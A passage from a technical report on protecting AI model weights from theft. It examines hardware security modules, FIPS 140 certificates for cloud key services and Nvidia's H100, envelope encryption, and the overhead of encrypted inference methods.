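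Careless handling can trigger the sensors in these Level 4 cards without an attack. IBM warns owners to keep the cards within specified temperature limits even in shipping and storage, because a card that detects tampering destroys its critical keys and never works again. Removing the batteries without keeping the card powered has the same effect.

The later 4764, 4765, 4767, 4768 and 4769 cards all achieved Level 4 under FIPS 140-2. IBM introduced the next card, the 4770, in 2022. A developer using one of these cards should show a FIPS 140-3 certificate for the exact model and firmware before claiming a current Level 4 validation.

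The 4758's envelope can't protect keys from an attack that doesn't involve opening the card. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge described how an insider with certain permissions could extract keys from a 4758 running IBM's banking software by sending valid commands in a combination the designers had not anticipated. The Level 4 validation covered the hardware and the basic firmware, but the weakness was in the application that ran on top. IBM later changed that software.

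#### Why the method suits keys

A 256-bit key occupies 32 bytes, so the four keys that the QASM erases after an intrusion total 128 bytes. A device can keep that much in one small battery-powered memory for years and erase it almost instantly. It doesn't need to erase anything else, because the rest is encrypted and unreadable without the keys. Unencrypted model weights are far larger and are spread across many chips that run hot and use a lot of power, which makes it much harder to enclose AI accelerators in the same kind of envelope.

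Keys are also easy to replace. If a false alarm wipes an HSM, the operator loses one device and some working time, but can load the keys into a new HSM from an encrypted backup. A designer can therefore set the alarm to trigger at the slightest sign of an attack. The backup also needs protection, because a thief who can obtain and decrypt it has no reason to attack the HSM.

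## Where weights are encrypted and where they must be readable

Weights can't stay in one protected place, the way a key can remain permanently inside an HSM, because the developer has to move them from storage to GPUs every time it starts a copy of the model. The table below traces that route.

| Place | On ordinary servers | What the developer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint storage | Encrypted | Encryption of the file before it reaches the storage system |
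| Network transfer | Encrypted, if the developer turns this on | The same |
| Host memory | Readable after decryption | Memory encryption by the CPU |
| Link from host to GPU | Readable | Encryption by the CPU and GPU |
| GPU memory | Readable | Isolation from other software |
| Arithmetic units | Readable | Nothing, in ordinary computation |
| Links between GPUs | Readable | Encryption on recent GPUs |
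| Copies for evaluation and fine-tuning | Encrypted in storage, readable when running | The same measures as for the main copy |
| Backups | Encrypted | A key kept apart from the backup |

### From the checkpoint to the GPU

During training, the developer regularly saves the model's state as a checkpoint so that a crash does not destroy the whole run. The finished model is a late checkpoint or a version derived from one.

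"Encrypted at rest" can describe two arrangements that protect against different attackers. In one, the drive or storage service encrypts whatever it receives and decrypts it for any user with permission to read the file. Someone who steals the drive gets only ciphertext, but an intruder who takes over an engineer's account gets readable weights. In the other, the developer encrypts the file before storing it, so the intruder also needs the key. Usually, a data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key, which can stay in an HSM, encrypts the data key. Either arrangement can use a validated module, so an assessor should ask which machine decrypts the file and for whom.

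The choice also affects how the weights are protected in transit. A file that the developer encrypts before storage stays encrypted all the way to the GPU server. If the storage service instead decrypts the file before sending it, the connection needs its own encryption, and the weights are readable at both ends.

The GPU server normally decrypts the file in host memory, the main memory attached to its CPU, and then copies the weights to the GPUs. An administrator with full control of the server may be able to read the weights there, as with a software library's keys. Some systems keep the weights in host memory after loading to restart quickly, which extends the exposure from minutes to as long as the server runs.

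Confidential computing can protect weights before they reach the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a mode in which the CPU encrypts a virtual machine's memory and data travels to the GPU encrypted with 256-bit AES. The GPU then decrypts the data and processes it.

Several GPUs usually share each layer. Each GPU multiplies by its own part of the table *W*, and the GPUs exchange mostly partial results. Weights also cross the links between GPUs when one GPU passes on a part it has loaded, or when a training system stores a fraction of the weights on each GPU and fetches the rest as needed. NVLink is Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, does not encrypt NVLink traffic in its eight-GPU confidential mode. Blackwell, the next generation, does.

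### Copies outside the main route

Developers also copy the weights for other purposes. One team may test a checkpoint on its own GPUs before release, another may fine-tune it into a specialised version, and engineers may convert it to a smaller number format. These copies can be as valuable to a thief as the original, but a developer that encrypts its production files with a key from a validated HSM may not have encrypted the copies the same way.

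Some copies of the weights may be outside the data centre. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a cross-industry group on securing frontier models, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Thiergart expected developers to scale this back. The remark was about the industry in general, so an assessor has to ask each developer for an inventory of copies. Backups are easier to protect because nobody runs a model directly from one, so a backup can stay encrypted until the developer needs to restore it.

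The GPU needs readable weights, but the developer can still limit which people and programs can access them. RAND (2024) observes that most uses do not require flexible read access to the full weights, and that interfaces designed to resist copying can protect them. For example, an evaluator can send prompts to a model and study its answers without permission to open the weight files.

### Why ordinary multiplication needs readable numbers

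Suppose a layer has two weights, 3 and 5, and receives the inputs 2 and 4. The correct result is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26.

In a common mode of AES, the module uses the key to generate a stream of random-looking bytes. It encrypts each byte of data by flipping its bits wherever the corresponding byte of the stream has a 1. If the next two bytes of the stream are 200 and 77, the weights 3 and 5 become 203 and 72. With inputs of 2 and 4, a GPU using the encrypted weights would compute 203 × 2 + 72 × 4 = 694 instead of 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. Decrypting 694 does not produce 26, because the cipher does not preserve sums or products.

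A chip designer could shorten the time the weights are readable by keeping them encrypted in GPU memory and decrypting them as the arithmetic units fetch them. The decryption circuits would have to be fast enough to keep up with the memory. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the H100's memory speed as 3.35 terabytes per second, enough to read all 80 gigabytes of its memory about 42 times a second. The GPU would also have to hold the key, and the arithmetic units would still receive readable weights.

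### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption uses ciphers that preserve sums and products. Recent work on language models mostly uses the CKKS scheme, in which one ciphertext contains thousands of numbers. A server can add and multiply these ciphertexts without the secret key, and the key's owner decrypts the result.

The computation is slow for two main reasons. Each multiplication uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications, so the server periodically has to restore that capacity in a slow step called bootstrapping. CKKS also cannot directly compute functions such as division and exponentials, which language models use between their matrix multiplications, so designers have to replace them with polynomials that require many more multiplications.

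Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, tested a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, almost all of them weights, on an input of 128 tokens (words or fragments of words). A single pass took 366.4 seconds on one H100, compared with 1,651.9 seconds for an older method on the same hardware. With the same model, You and colleagues processed 128 encrypted tokens in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

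An H100 can read this model's 16 GB of weights, stored at 16 bits each, in about 5 milliseconds, so an unencrypted pass over 128 tokens should take roughly 10 milliseconds. On this estimate, the faster of the two systems is about 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference on one GPU.

These systems would not protect the weights from a thief even if homomorphic encryption were fast. They hide the customer's prompt from the developer, whose server holds the weights in readable form. Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude the server's weights from what they protect, and *Fiona* (2026), another homomorphic system, has the same arrangement.

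To hide the weights from its own server, a developer would have to encrypt them too. Each multiplication by a weight would then involve two ciphertexts, which has substantially higher overhead, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026). The weights would also need far more memory. With the settings You and colleagues use to test bootstrapping, a full-size ciphertext takes up about 23 MB and holds at most 32,768 numbers, or roughly 700 bytes per number. At that rate, the 16 GB of weights would grow to more than 5 TB.

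### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation splits each secret number into random-looking shares held by different servers. Suppose two servers use arithmetic that wraps around to zero after 255. The developer could split the weight 3 into 200 and 59, which add up to 259, or 3 after wrapping. To multiply the weight by 2, each server doubles its own share, which gives 144 and 118. These add up to 262, or 6 after wrapping, which is the correct answer, and neither server has held the weight itself.

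If the input is secret as well, the servers have to exchange messages to multiply, and the functions between matrix multiplications require many more exchanges. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports that a pass over 128 tokens on two servers with one GPU each took 1.07 seconds for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 5.1 seconds for the larger GPT-Neo. Each pass also used up about 12 GB of keys for GPT-2 and 66 GB for GPT-Neo. These keys have to be prepared in advance and work only once. *FuseFSS* treats the weights as public by default, though its method can also work with weights split into shares.

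Larger models take minutes per token. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), PUMA, a three-server system from 2023, took about five minutes per token to run a model with 7 billion parameters. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports about eight minutes per token for BumbleBee, a two-party system that ran on CPUs. It also cites benchmarks in which hardware isolation added less than 7% to ordinary running time.

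*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems based on homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation or both. It found that the largest conventional model anyone had run under full encryption had 13 billion parameters, a record unchanged since 2024, while public models had reached about a trillion. It also projected the time per token for larger models from published results.

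| System | Published, 7–13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| PUMA | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS, one request at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

Unencrypted inference with a 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token, so the encrypted methods are between 1,000 and 100,000 times slower. SIGMA's times exclude preparing its one-time keys, which would total about 1.4 TB per pass at 70 billion parameters. The table is a poor basis for ranking the systems. Das and colleagues give almost 14 minutes for BumbleBee instead of eight, probably because test conditions differed. They also found that only one of 1,891 possible pairs of systems had directly comparable published results. But even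 a large error in these projections would leave the methods far too slow for an ordinary chatbot.

The term "model privacy" can mislead an assessor because Das and colleagues define it as hiding the weights from the client. Of the 62 systems, 49 protect both the input and the model. But when the two parties are the client and the developer, the developer's server can still hold readable weights, which a thief who breaks in can take.

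Splitting the weights between servers would address this threat if nobody can obtain all the shares. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes the parties as "non-colluding", which in practice requires separate operators. If the same administrators manage every server, an intruder with one administrator's account could collect the shares and add them together to recover the weights. A developer that claims its frontier model stays encrypted during inference should therefore name the method, show who holds the keys or shares, and explain how it avoids these slowdowns.

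### How much memory the weights occupy

The size of the weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. One trillion parameters at 8 bits, or one byte, occupy 1 TB. An H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory can hold only part of that, so the weights alone need at least 13 such GPUs. At 16 bits they occupy 2 TB and need at least 25, and at 4 bits they occupy 0.5 TB and need at least seven.

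A working system needs more memory than this, because the GPUs also store intermediate results and data about each user's conversation. Developers commonly use servers with eight GPUs each, so a realistic minimum for the 8-bit model is two servers, or 16 GPUs. The confidential modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe assign at most eight GPUs to one virtual machine. A copy of the model on 16 GPUs would therefore need at least two virtual machines, and the developer would have to encrypt the traffic between them separately.

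Training takes much more memory. A common set-up calculates with 16-bit numbers but keeps more precise values for the updates. It uses about 16 bytes per parameter:

- 2 bytes for the weight used in the calculations;
- 2 bytes for the gradient, which indicates how to change the weight;
- 4 bytes for a more precise master copy of the weight;
- 8 bytes for two running averages that the optimizer, the program that updates the weights, uses to choose the size of each change.

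For one trillion parameters, this comes to 16 TB, or the full memory of 200 GPUs with 80 GB each, not counting intermediate results. A thief who wants only to run the model needs the 2 TB of 16-bit weights and could convert them to 8 bits, which would take 1 TB.

A checkpoint used to resume training must include the master copy and the running averages, about 12 TB in total. A developer that keeps 20 of these checkpoints has 240 TB to protect in storage, all of which can be encrypted.

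RAND expects the large size of frontier models to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. At 10 gigabits per second, copying 1 TB out of a data centre takes about 13 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, it takes about 22 hours, which gives the security team much more time to notice. A FIPS 140-3 certificate for the storage encryption is no evidence that the developer has set such a limit.

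### How many readable copies a fleet contains

The number of copies of a model a developer is running equals the number of GPUs it assigns to the model divided by the number each copy needs. If a developer assigns 10,000 GPUs with 80 GB each to the trillion-parameter model, stores its weights at 8 bits, and uses 16 GPUs per copy, those GPUs hold 625 complete copies, or 625 TB of readable weights, across 1,250 servers.

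The result depends heavily on these assumptions. With 100,000 GPUs, there would be 6,250 copies. With 16-bit weights, each copy would need 25 GPUs, rounded up to 32 to fill whole servers, so 10,000 GPUs would hold only 312 copies. If each GPU had 160 GB of memory, an 8-bit copy would fit in one server, so 10,000 GPUs would hold 1,250 copies. An assessor can do the same calculation with the developer's own figures.

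A thief needs only one copy of the weights. In the first example, the thief could read the GPU memory of two of the 1,250 servers that together hold a copy, or find a complete copy elsewhere, such as in the host memory of a machine that loads the model. All 625 copies may have come from one encrypted file with one 32-byte data key. The HSM protects that key in one place, but the developer has to protect the readable weights on every server in the fleet.

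### How the standard treats weights

Weights are normally user data, not security parameters, so a module that decrypts a weight file handles the data key and the weights under different rules.

| Stage | Data key | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The module must protect a secret key on its way in, by a trusted channel at Level 3 | Encrypted data arrives through the ordinary data input |
| Exit | The same protection applies if the key leaves | The module returns readable data to the authorised user |
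| Erasure | The module must provide a way to erase unprotected secrets | No rule requires anyone to erase the copy outside |

Some of the other rules for the module still help protect the weights while it is processing them. Operator authentication, required from Level 2 up, keeps unauthorised users from requesting decryption, and a module that fails a self-test must block data output.

The certified protection ends when the module returns the readable weights to an authorised program. If the program then writes them to an unencrypted disk or sends them to an intruder's server, the module has still worked as its certificate describes. The protection could extend further only if a vendor drew the module's boundary around the accelerators and declared the weights to be security parameters.

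The end of this obligation also limits what tamper response can achieve. Suppose someone drills into the HSM that holds the wrapping key, and the device erases its secrets. Without a backup of that key, nobody can decrypt the stored weight file, and new servers can't load the model. But the 625 copies already in GPU memory keep running, and anyone who can read that memory can still steal the weights. To remove those copies, the developer has to shut down the servers or overwrite their memory.

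## What hardware security modules and other certified modules protect

Developers usually protect stored weights with envelope encryption, which uses the two keys described earlier. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key in an HSM encrypts the data key. A thief who copies the encrypted file also needs the data key, and can get it from the HSM only by breaking into the device or sending a request that the device accepts. The HSM's certificate is good evidence of protection against a break-in, but it provides little information about which people and machines can send such a request.

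### Envelope encryption step by step

Suppose a developer has finished training a model, stores the 1 TB checkpoint, and later loads it onto a serving machine.

1. An administrator has the HSM generate a wrapping key and marks it as non-exportable, so nobody can take it out in readable form. The HSM is typically a Level 3 module.
2. The server holding the checkpoint obtains a data key, a random 256-bit number. The HSM can generate it, or a software library on the server can. If the library has a certificate, it is usually at Level 1.
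3. The software library encrypts the checkpoint with the data key. At this point, the server's memory contains both the readable weights and the readable data key.
4. The server sends the data key to the HSM, which encrypts it with the wrapping key and returns the result. The server stores this wrapped data key beside the encrypted checkpoint and erases its readable copy.
5. Later, the serving machine fetches both files and requests the data key. An access-control system checks the machine's identity and permissions. In a cloud service, this is ordinary software outside the HSM, so no certified module makes the decision.
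6. The HSM decrypts the data key and returns it. A software library, again usually Level 1, encrypts the connection.
7. A software library on the serving machine decrypts the checkpoint in host memory, and the machine copies the weights to its GPUs.
8. The serving machine erases the data key. A validated library must provide a way to erase the keys it holds, but the program that uses the library also has to delete any copies of its own.

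Level 3 hardware protects the wrapping key, but in steps 3 and 7 Level 1 software uses the data key on an ordinary server, where an administrator may be able to read it. A developer might still describe the whole process as "protected by Level 3 hardware".

Changing the wrapping key takes little work with envelope encryption, because the HSM only has to re-encrypt the 32-byte data key and the 1 TB file stays as it is. But if a thief has already obtained the data key, a new wrapping key doesn't help. The developer would have to encrypt the checkpoint again with a new data key, and the thief could still read any copy of the old file.

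Cloud services add more layers of encryption. Google Cloud's *Cloud HSM architecture*, last updated in October 2025, describes how an HSM creates a customer's key and immediately encrypts it with a regional key that stays inside the HSMs of that region. Google's key management service encrypts the encrypted key again and stores it in a database. When the customer uses the key, the service removes the outer layer and sends the still-encrypted key to an HSM, which checks that nobody has altered it, decrypts it and performs the operation. The customer's key therefore leaves the HSM only in encrypted form, like the key blobs of Entrust's nShield.

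### Why the HSM handles the key and not the model

If an HSM could process 1 GB per second, it would need about 17 minutes to decrypt a 1 TB checkpoint, whereas unwrapping the 32-byte data key takes one short operation.

The 1 GB per second is an assumption, but published figures for one widely used device, Marvell's LiquidSecurity 2 (LS2), allow a rough check. The LS2 is an HSM on an expansion card, designed for large cloud providers. ABI Research's *Marvell Releases LiquidSecurity 2 HSM* lists its speed as 1 million operations per second with AES-GCM, a common mode of AES, up from 300,000 for the previous model. Because these figures count operations rather than bytes, the time to process 1 TB depends on how much data each operation handles.

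| Data per operation | Speed at 1 million operations per second | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bytes, one AES block | 16 MB per second | 17 hours |
| 32 bytes, one data key | 32 MB per second | 9 hours |
| 1,000 bytes | 1 GB per second | 17 minutes |

The original assumption therefore corresponds to 1,000 bytes per operation. Larger operations might process data faster, up to the limits of the card's circuits and its connection to the server.

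The difference is greater for a whole fleet. In the earlier example of 625 copies on 1,250 servers, each server needs the data key once, when it starts. At the published rate, one LS2 could unwrap the key 1,250 times in just over a millisecond, not counting network delays. Sending all 625 TB of weights through the same card at 1 GB per second would take about a week.

Inference would be even less practical, because an H100 reads its own memory at more than 3,000 times the assumed speed of the HSM. ABI Research notes that the LS2 can run custom code, but the card is built for key operations and cannot replace a rack of GPUs.

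### What the joint government guidance recommends

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) recommends this use of HSMs specifically for AI. It is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies, and the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is written for organisations that run AI systems developed by someone else, especially in "high-threat, high-value environments". That includes a company hosting another developer's weights but not a developer running its own model, although much of the advice would suit both.

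The agencies mention HSMs in three places:

- Organisations should encrypt sensitive information at rest, including weights, outputs and logs, and store the keys in an HSM "for later on-demand decryption".
- They should archive an encrypted copy of each release of a model, together with a hash, a short value that reveals any change to the file. The hashes, the keys or both should be in a secure vault or HSM, so that nobody can reach the keys and the encrypted model in the same place.
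- They should "aggressively isolate weight storage". The examples are a protected storage vault, a highly restricted network zone, or "using an HSM".

The last item appears to suggest putting the weights themselves in an HSM, but the agencies do not explain how that would work. The wording could equally mean encrypting the weights with a key from an HSM, which fits the other two recommendations and the way HSMs are built. A small model might fit inside a device with enough storage, but HSMs are designed to hold keys and are poorly suited to storing a 1 TB checkpoint. Even if the weights fit, they would have to leave the HSM before a GPU could use them.

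In their April 2024 guidance, NSA and its partners do not ask for FIPS 140-3 validation or a particular Level, so a developer can follow the guidance with an unvalidated HSM. The agencies also recommend access controls for the weights that include two-person control, protection of weight storage against side-channel attacks, and irretrievable deletion of models and keys after any process that exposes them. An HSM certificate is not evidence that a developer has taken any of these measures. An assessor should check whether the agencies have issued newer guidance.

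### Choices in the design of a key system

#### Dedicated HSM or cloud key service

With a dedicated HSM, the developer can inspect the device, read its firmware version and control who administers it, but also has to arrange backups, spare devices and updates. Options include Entrust's nShield 5s and the Thales Luna T7. ExecutiveBiz reports that the Luna T7 has FIPS 140-3 certificate 5450 and is built into several Thales products, including a network appliance and a hosted service. As with the nShield, the certificate covers only the module, not the rest of the product that contains it.

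In a cloud key service, the provider runs the HSMs and developers use them through an ordinary programming interface, which can remove some risks. According to Google Cloud, its narrower interface prevents an attacker who breaks into a customer's account from wiping a whole HSM, and the service waits 30 days by default before destroying a key. Several Google engineers must verify a device's configuration before it goes into service. These precautions are useful, but they are Google's procedures, and the HSM's certificate does not cover them.

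The provider also controls the firmware, so the developer depends on the provider to run a validated version. A developer can instead keep its keys in an external system connected to the cloud. Google says it cannot access the key material in this arrangement. But if the serving machines are also in Google's cloud, the data key and the weights still become readable there.

#### Exportable or non-exportable keys

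If a wrapping key is exportable, someone with the right permissions can copy it and use it later without the HSM. With a non-exportable key, an intruder has to keep sending requests to the HSM, where the developer can log them and cut off access. The HSM enforces the ban on export, so this is one of the features a certificate supports best. The ban covers only the wrapping key, because the data key has to leave the HSM for the serving machine to decrypt the weights.

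Google's HSMs sign a statement about each key when they create or import it. A customer can use the statement to check that the key is not extractable and that the HSM is genuine and running in FIPS mode. An assessor can ask the developer for this statement, which is stronger evidence than a screenshot of a settings page.

An imported key needs more care. The certificate for the HSM behind AWS's key service includes a caveat that there is no assurance of the minimum security of keys loaded from outside. If the developer generated the wrapping key on a laptop and then imported it, a copy may remain on the laptop, where the HSM cannot protect it.

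#### Approval by several people

An HSM or key service can require several people to approve certain operations, so that one dishonest or compromised administrator can't perform them alone. In Google's single-tenant service, which gives each customer its own section of the HSMs, at least two designated people must approve every change to the customer's instance. They sign their approvals with private keys created outside Google Cloud. They don't have to approve each use of a key, so a server with permission to decrypt can do so without their involvement.

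This is hard to avoid in production. If 1,250 servers restart overnight, two people can't sensibly approve 1,250 requests. Human approval is more practical for rare actions, such as changing who may use the wrapping key or decrypting an archived checkpoint. When a developer claims two-person control, an assessor should ask for a list of the actions that need it. If cloud software collects the approvals, the HSM's certificate doesn't cover that software either.

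#### Release of keys only after attestation

Attested key release makes access depend on the state of the machine as well as its credentials. A typical system works as follows.

1. The serving machine starts in a confidential computing mode and creates a temporary key pair in protected memory.
2. Its hardware signs a report that identifies the processor, the software it has loaded and the temporary public key.
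3. A verification service checks the signature and compares the software with a list the developer has approved.
4. If the report passes, the key service has the HSM unwrap the data key and encrypts it with the temporary public key. Only the machine that holds the matching private key can read it.

An intruder with a stolen password can't then simply request the data key from their own computer, and a server running modified software should fail the check. Of these choices, only this one directly tests where the key is going. It doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw that lets an intruder read the weights after the check, and it depends on the attestation hardware resisting attack.

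The HSM's certificate covers the unwrapping in step 4. It does not normally cover the processor that signs the report, the verification service or the list of approved software. The report should also include the GPU. If the system checks only the CPU, it may release the key to a genuine protected virtual machine that then sends the weights to an unprotected GPU.

The word "attestation" can cause confusion here because Google's signed statements cover the keys and the HSMs that hold them, but not the machine that will use the data key. A developer can truthfully say that its keys are attested even if it releases them to any server with a valid password.

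### Certificates of the main cloud HSMs

| Service | Certificate | Standard and Level | Recorded status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Key Management Service | 4884 | FIPS 140-3 Level 3, interim | Sunset date 17 November 2026 |
| AWS CloudHSM, hsm2m.medium | 4703 | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 | Active, sunset date 5 June 2029 |
| Google Cloud HSM | 4399 | FIPS 140-2 Level 3 | Historical |
| Azure Managed HSM and Key Vault Premium | Ask Microsoft for the number | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for new keys | Check under that number |

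#### Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs a shared key service, KMS, and rents out dedicated HSMs through CloudHSM. NIST's *Certificate #4884* (2024) covers the HSM behind KMS, a standalone appliance whose boundary is its secure chassis. The appliance keeps its keys only in volatile memory and erases them as soon as it detects physical tampering.

This was an interim validation, which carries less assurance because the government reviewed the submissions less rigorously, according to atsec's *Final call to submit for interim validation*. A developer relying on KMS after the sunset date should show a newer certificate or a NIST record with a later date. AWS has been preparing a successor, firmware 2.4.0 for the same hardware version, which sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT entry* lists as under test from 25 May 2026. Certificate 4884 covers firmware 1.8.104, so it would not apply to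 a device running the new version.

CloudHSM has a longer-lasting certificate. AWS says its hsm2m.medium devices rely on certificate 4703, which is for Marvell's LS2. NIST's *Certificate #4703* describes a card that plugs into a server, so the certified boundary includes the card but not the server or the AWS service around it.

#### Google Cloud

The certificate Google cites for Cloud HSM, 4399, was issued under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, and NIST's *Certificate #4399* lists it as historical. NIST's *Certificate #4700* is a newer FIPS 140-3 Level 3 validation for the same family of Marvell cards, and it includes both hardware models Google says it uses. But it covers firmware 2.09-0702, while Google says its cards run version 3.4, builds 09 and 10. Based on these details, a Google customer can't claim the FIPS 140-3 validation for its HSM keys. In August 2026, Google Cloud still described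 these keys as protected by FIPS 140-2 Level 3 hardware.

Google's cheaper software keys use a library validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 1. A customer who prioritized the newer standard could therefore choose them and lose the physical protection of an HSM. The older hardware is probably the better choice for protecting weights, as long as the developer describes its validation accurately.

sec-certs' *Google HSM* (2026) records certificate 5272, a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 validation from May 2026, for a single embedded chip named "Google HSM". Google says its Cloud HSM service uses Marvell's expansion cards, so an assessor should not accept this certificate for Cloud HSM without evidence that Google has changed the hardware.

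#### Microsoft Azure

Microsoft announced on its security blog that it had moved Azure Managed HSM and Azure Key Vault Premium to firmware validated at FIPS 140-3 Level 3 in all its public cloud regions (chenkaren, 2025, *Azure Managed HSM and Azure Key Vault Premium are now FIPS 140-3*). Marvell says its LiquidSecurity HSMs power these services. That product line has at least two FIPS 140-3 certificates, so an assessor needs the certificate number and firmware version from Microsoft.

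Older keys may have weaker protection. Microsoft's *About keys* explains that Key Vault has two hardware platforms, one at FIPS 140-2 Level 2 and the other at FIPS 140-3 Level 3, and that a key's platform depends on when the customer created the key. The "hsmPlatform" attribute shows which platform protects a particular version of a key. If a developer's wrapping key is on the older platform, the developer can create a new version and use it to wrap the data keys again.

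Like the nShield 5s certificate, the FIPS 140-3 certificates above for AWS, Marvell and Google have no rating for non-invasive security, which covers resistance to side-channel attacks. However, NSA and its partners recommend protecting weight storage against these attacks.

### Drives, network engines, TPMs and software libraries

Several other kinds of certified module may handle the weights or their keys. They are often at Level 1 or 2, and each protects against a fairly narrow set of attacks.

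A self-encrypting drive holds its own key and protects the weights stored on it if someone steals the drive, returns it for repair or throws it away. It does not protect them from an intruder on the running server. Wiping the drive by erasing its key is also much faster than overwriting terabytes of data.

Storage encryption engines do similar work in a separate circuit or a storage service. For example, NIST's *Certificate #5288* covers an engine in Google's Tensor phone chip. It is a Level 1 module, and the certificate's caveat gives no assurance about the security of keys that come from outside the module. The same issue can arise in data centres, where an engine can encrypt correctly with a key that another component generated badly or stored insecurely, so the assessor has to trace where the key comes from.

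Network encryption engines protect weights only while they move between machines. In June 2026, AWS had two relevant modules under review, neither of them yet certified. One was a set of network encryption modules, which sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows at the stage where the government and the laboratory resolve comments. The other was a security engine for AWS's Nitro cards, which handle networking and storage for its servers. sec-certs shows that the engine had reached finalisation after more than a year on the modules-in-process list.

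A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security chip in a computer. It stores keys and records hashes of the software that loads as the machine starts. The owner can set it to release a disk key only if those hashes match approved values, which helps protect the disk's data from a thief who boots the server with other software. The TPM's certificate covers the chip and its cryptography. It doesn't show that the approved software is secure, or that the server's owner has turned this feature on.

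Software libraries do most of the encryption and decryption of weights because they run on the server's CPU and can process large files quickly. Help Net Security's *Amazon Linux 2023 achieves FIPS 140-3 validation* shows that an operating system's name is not enough to identify the validated module. When it was published, the kernel's encryption code had a Level 1 validation, but OpenSSL and three other libraries were still going through validation. A program that decrypted weights with OpenSSL would therefore not have been using a validated module, even though the vendor had announced the system as validated.

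### How weights can leak while the HSM works correctly

The most serious weakness is a compromised server that has permission to decrypt. An intruder who controls the server doesn't need the wrapping key, because they can request the data key as the server normally does. The request is valid, so even a Level 4 HSM would return the key.

Envelope encryption also makes this theft hard to spot from the HSM's records. Decrypting the whole model takes a single 32-byte request. If all 1,250 servers restart, the log contains 1,250 legitimate requests, and an intruder might add only one more. A limit on requests would not stop the theft, so the developer needs to look for requests at unusual times or from unusual machines, and for large transfers out of the data centre. Google's service always logs administrative actions, but customers have to turn on data-access logging, so an assessor should ask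 whether the developer has turned it on for its wrapping keys.

An intruder can bypass the HSM if a data key is left in memory. A program may keep the key after loading the model so that it can restart quickly, or a crash may write the server's memory, including the key, to disk. Anyone with both the key and the encrypted checkpoint can decrypt the checkpoint on their own computer, even if the wrapping key has since been disabled. Using a different data key for each checkpoint limits the loss from one leaked key to one version of the model.

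A thief who takes an unencrypted copy of the weights, such as one an evaluation team has kept, does not even need the data key. The developer's HSM logs will contain nothing unusual.

Over-broad access roles are easier to miss, because each setting may look reasonable on its own. Suppose the developer keeps its weights in a cloud storage service that encrypts them with the developer's own HSM key. In Google's version, the key service checks that the storage service has permission to use the key, but not that the person reading the file does. An engineer who can read the storage folder therefore gets decrypted weights without any permission on the key. If 300 employees have that role, a thief who takes over any one of their accounts can read the weights.

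Encrypting the checkpoint before upload reduces this risk, provided that only the machines that load the model have permission to unwrap the data key. The developer also has to restrict who can change those permissions, since an administrator who can grant themselves permission can then obtain the key.

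## What the validation of Nvidia's H100 GPU covers

Nvidia's H100 Tensor Core GPU has a FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 2 (certificate 5446), which appears to contradict the claim that FIPS 140-3 protection ends before the weights reach the GPU. If the certified boundary encloses the GPU's memory, readable weights can be inside a validated module. A developer that runs its model on H100s would then have a stronger claim to FIPS 140-3 protection for its weights than one whose only certificate is for an HSM.

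Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia through the validation, announced it in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. The announcement gives the certificate number and the Level and refers readers to NIST's website for the security policy. It does not describe the module's boundary, the services and keys the laboratory tested, or any caveats. It therefore shows that a module under the H100's name met Level 2, but not whether that module included GPU memory. An assessor has to find that out from the security policy before giving the certificate any weight as protection for the model.

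Corsec does not claim in the announcement that the laboratory tested the H100's confidential computing. It writes that the validation confirms "the product meets rigorous government security requirements for protecting sensitive data", and it mentions the built-in confidential computing in a separate paragraph about the H100.

### Where the boundary could run

A vendor can draw a boundary in or around a GPU in several ways, with different results for the weights.

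| Possible boundary | GPU memory | What Level 2 would then support |
|---|---|---|
| A security processor inside the GPU die | Outside | The module guards the keys its policy lists, such as those for attestation |
| The GPU package, which contains the die and the memory beside it | Inside | The package also has an opaque covering and shows signs of tampering |
| The circuit board that carries the package | Inside | The same for the whole board, apart from any excluded components |

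The module's name doesn't establish whether Nvidia defined the module as the whole GPU or as a sub-chip module inside it. Some chip makers name the security block. For example, sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), a copy of the modules-in-process list from July, includes AMD's "ASP Cryptographic CoProcessor". Nvidia's entry is "H100 Tensor Core GPU", which suggests the whole GPU but would also fit a sub-chip module.

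Even with the widest boundary, the weights would count as user data rather than critical security parameters, unless Nvidia had declared otherwise. Level 2 requires tamper evidence but not automatic erasure. The H100 might have a higher rating for physical security alone, but Corsec gives only the overall level.

GPU memory normally loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a thief who unplugs an H100 and carries it away is unlikely to get the weights. The greater danger is an attacker who controls the server while the GPU is running. Nvidia uses confidential computing to defend against that attacker.

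### How GPU confidential computing works

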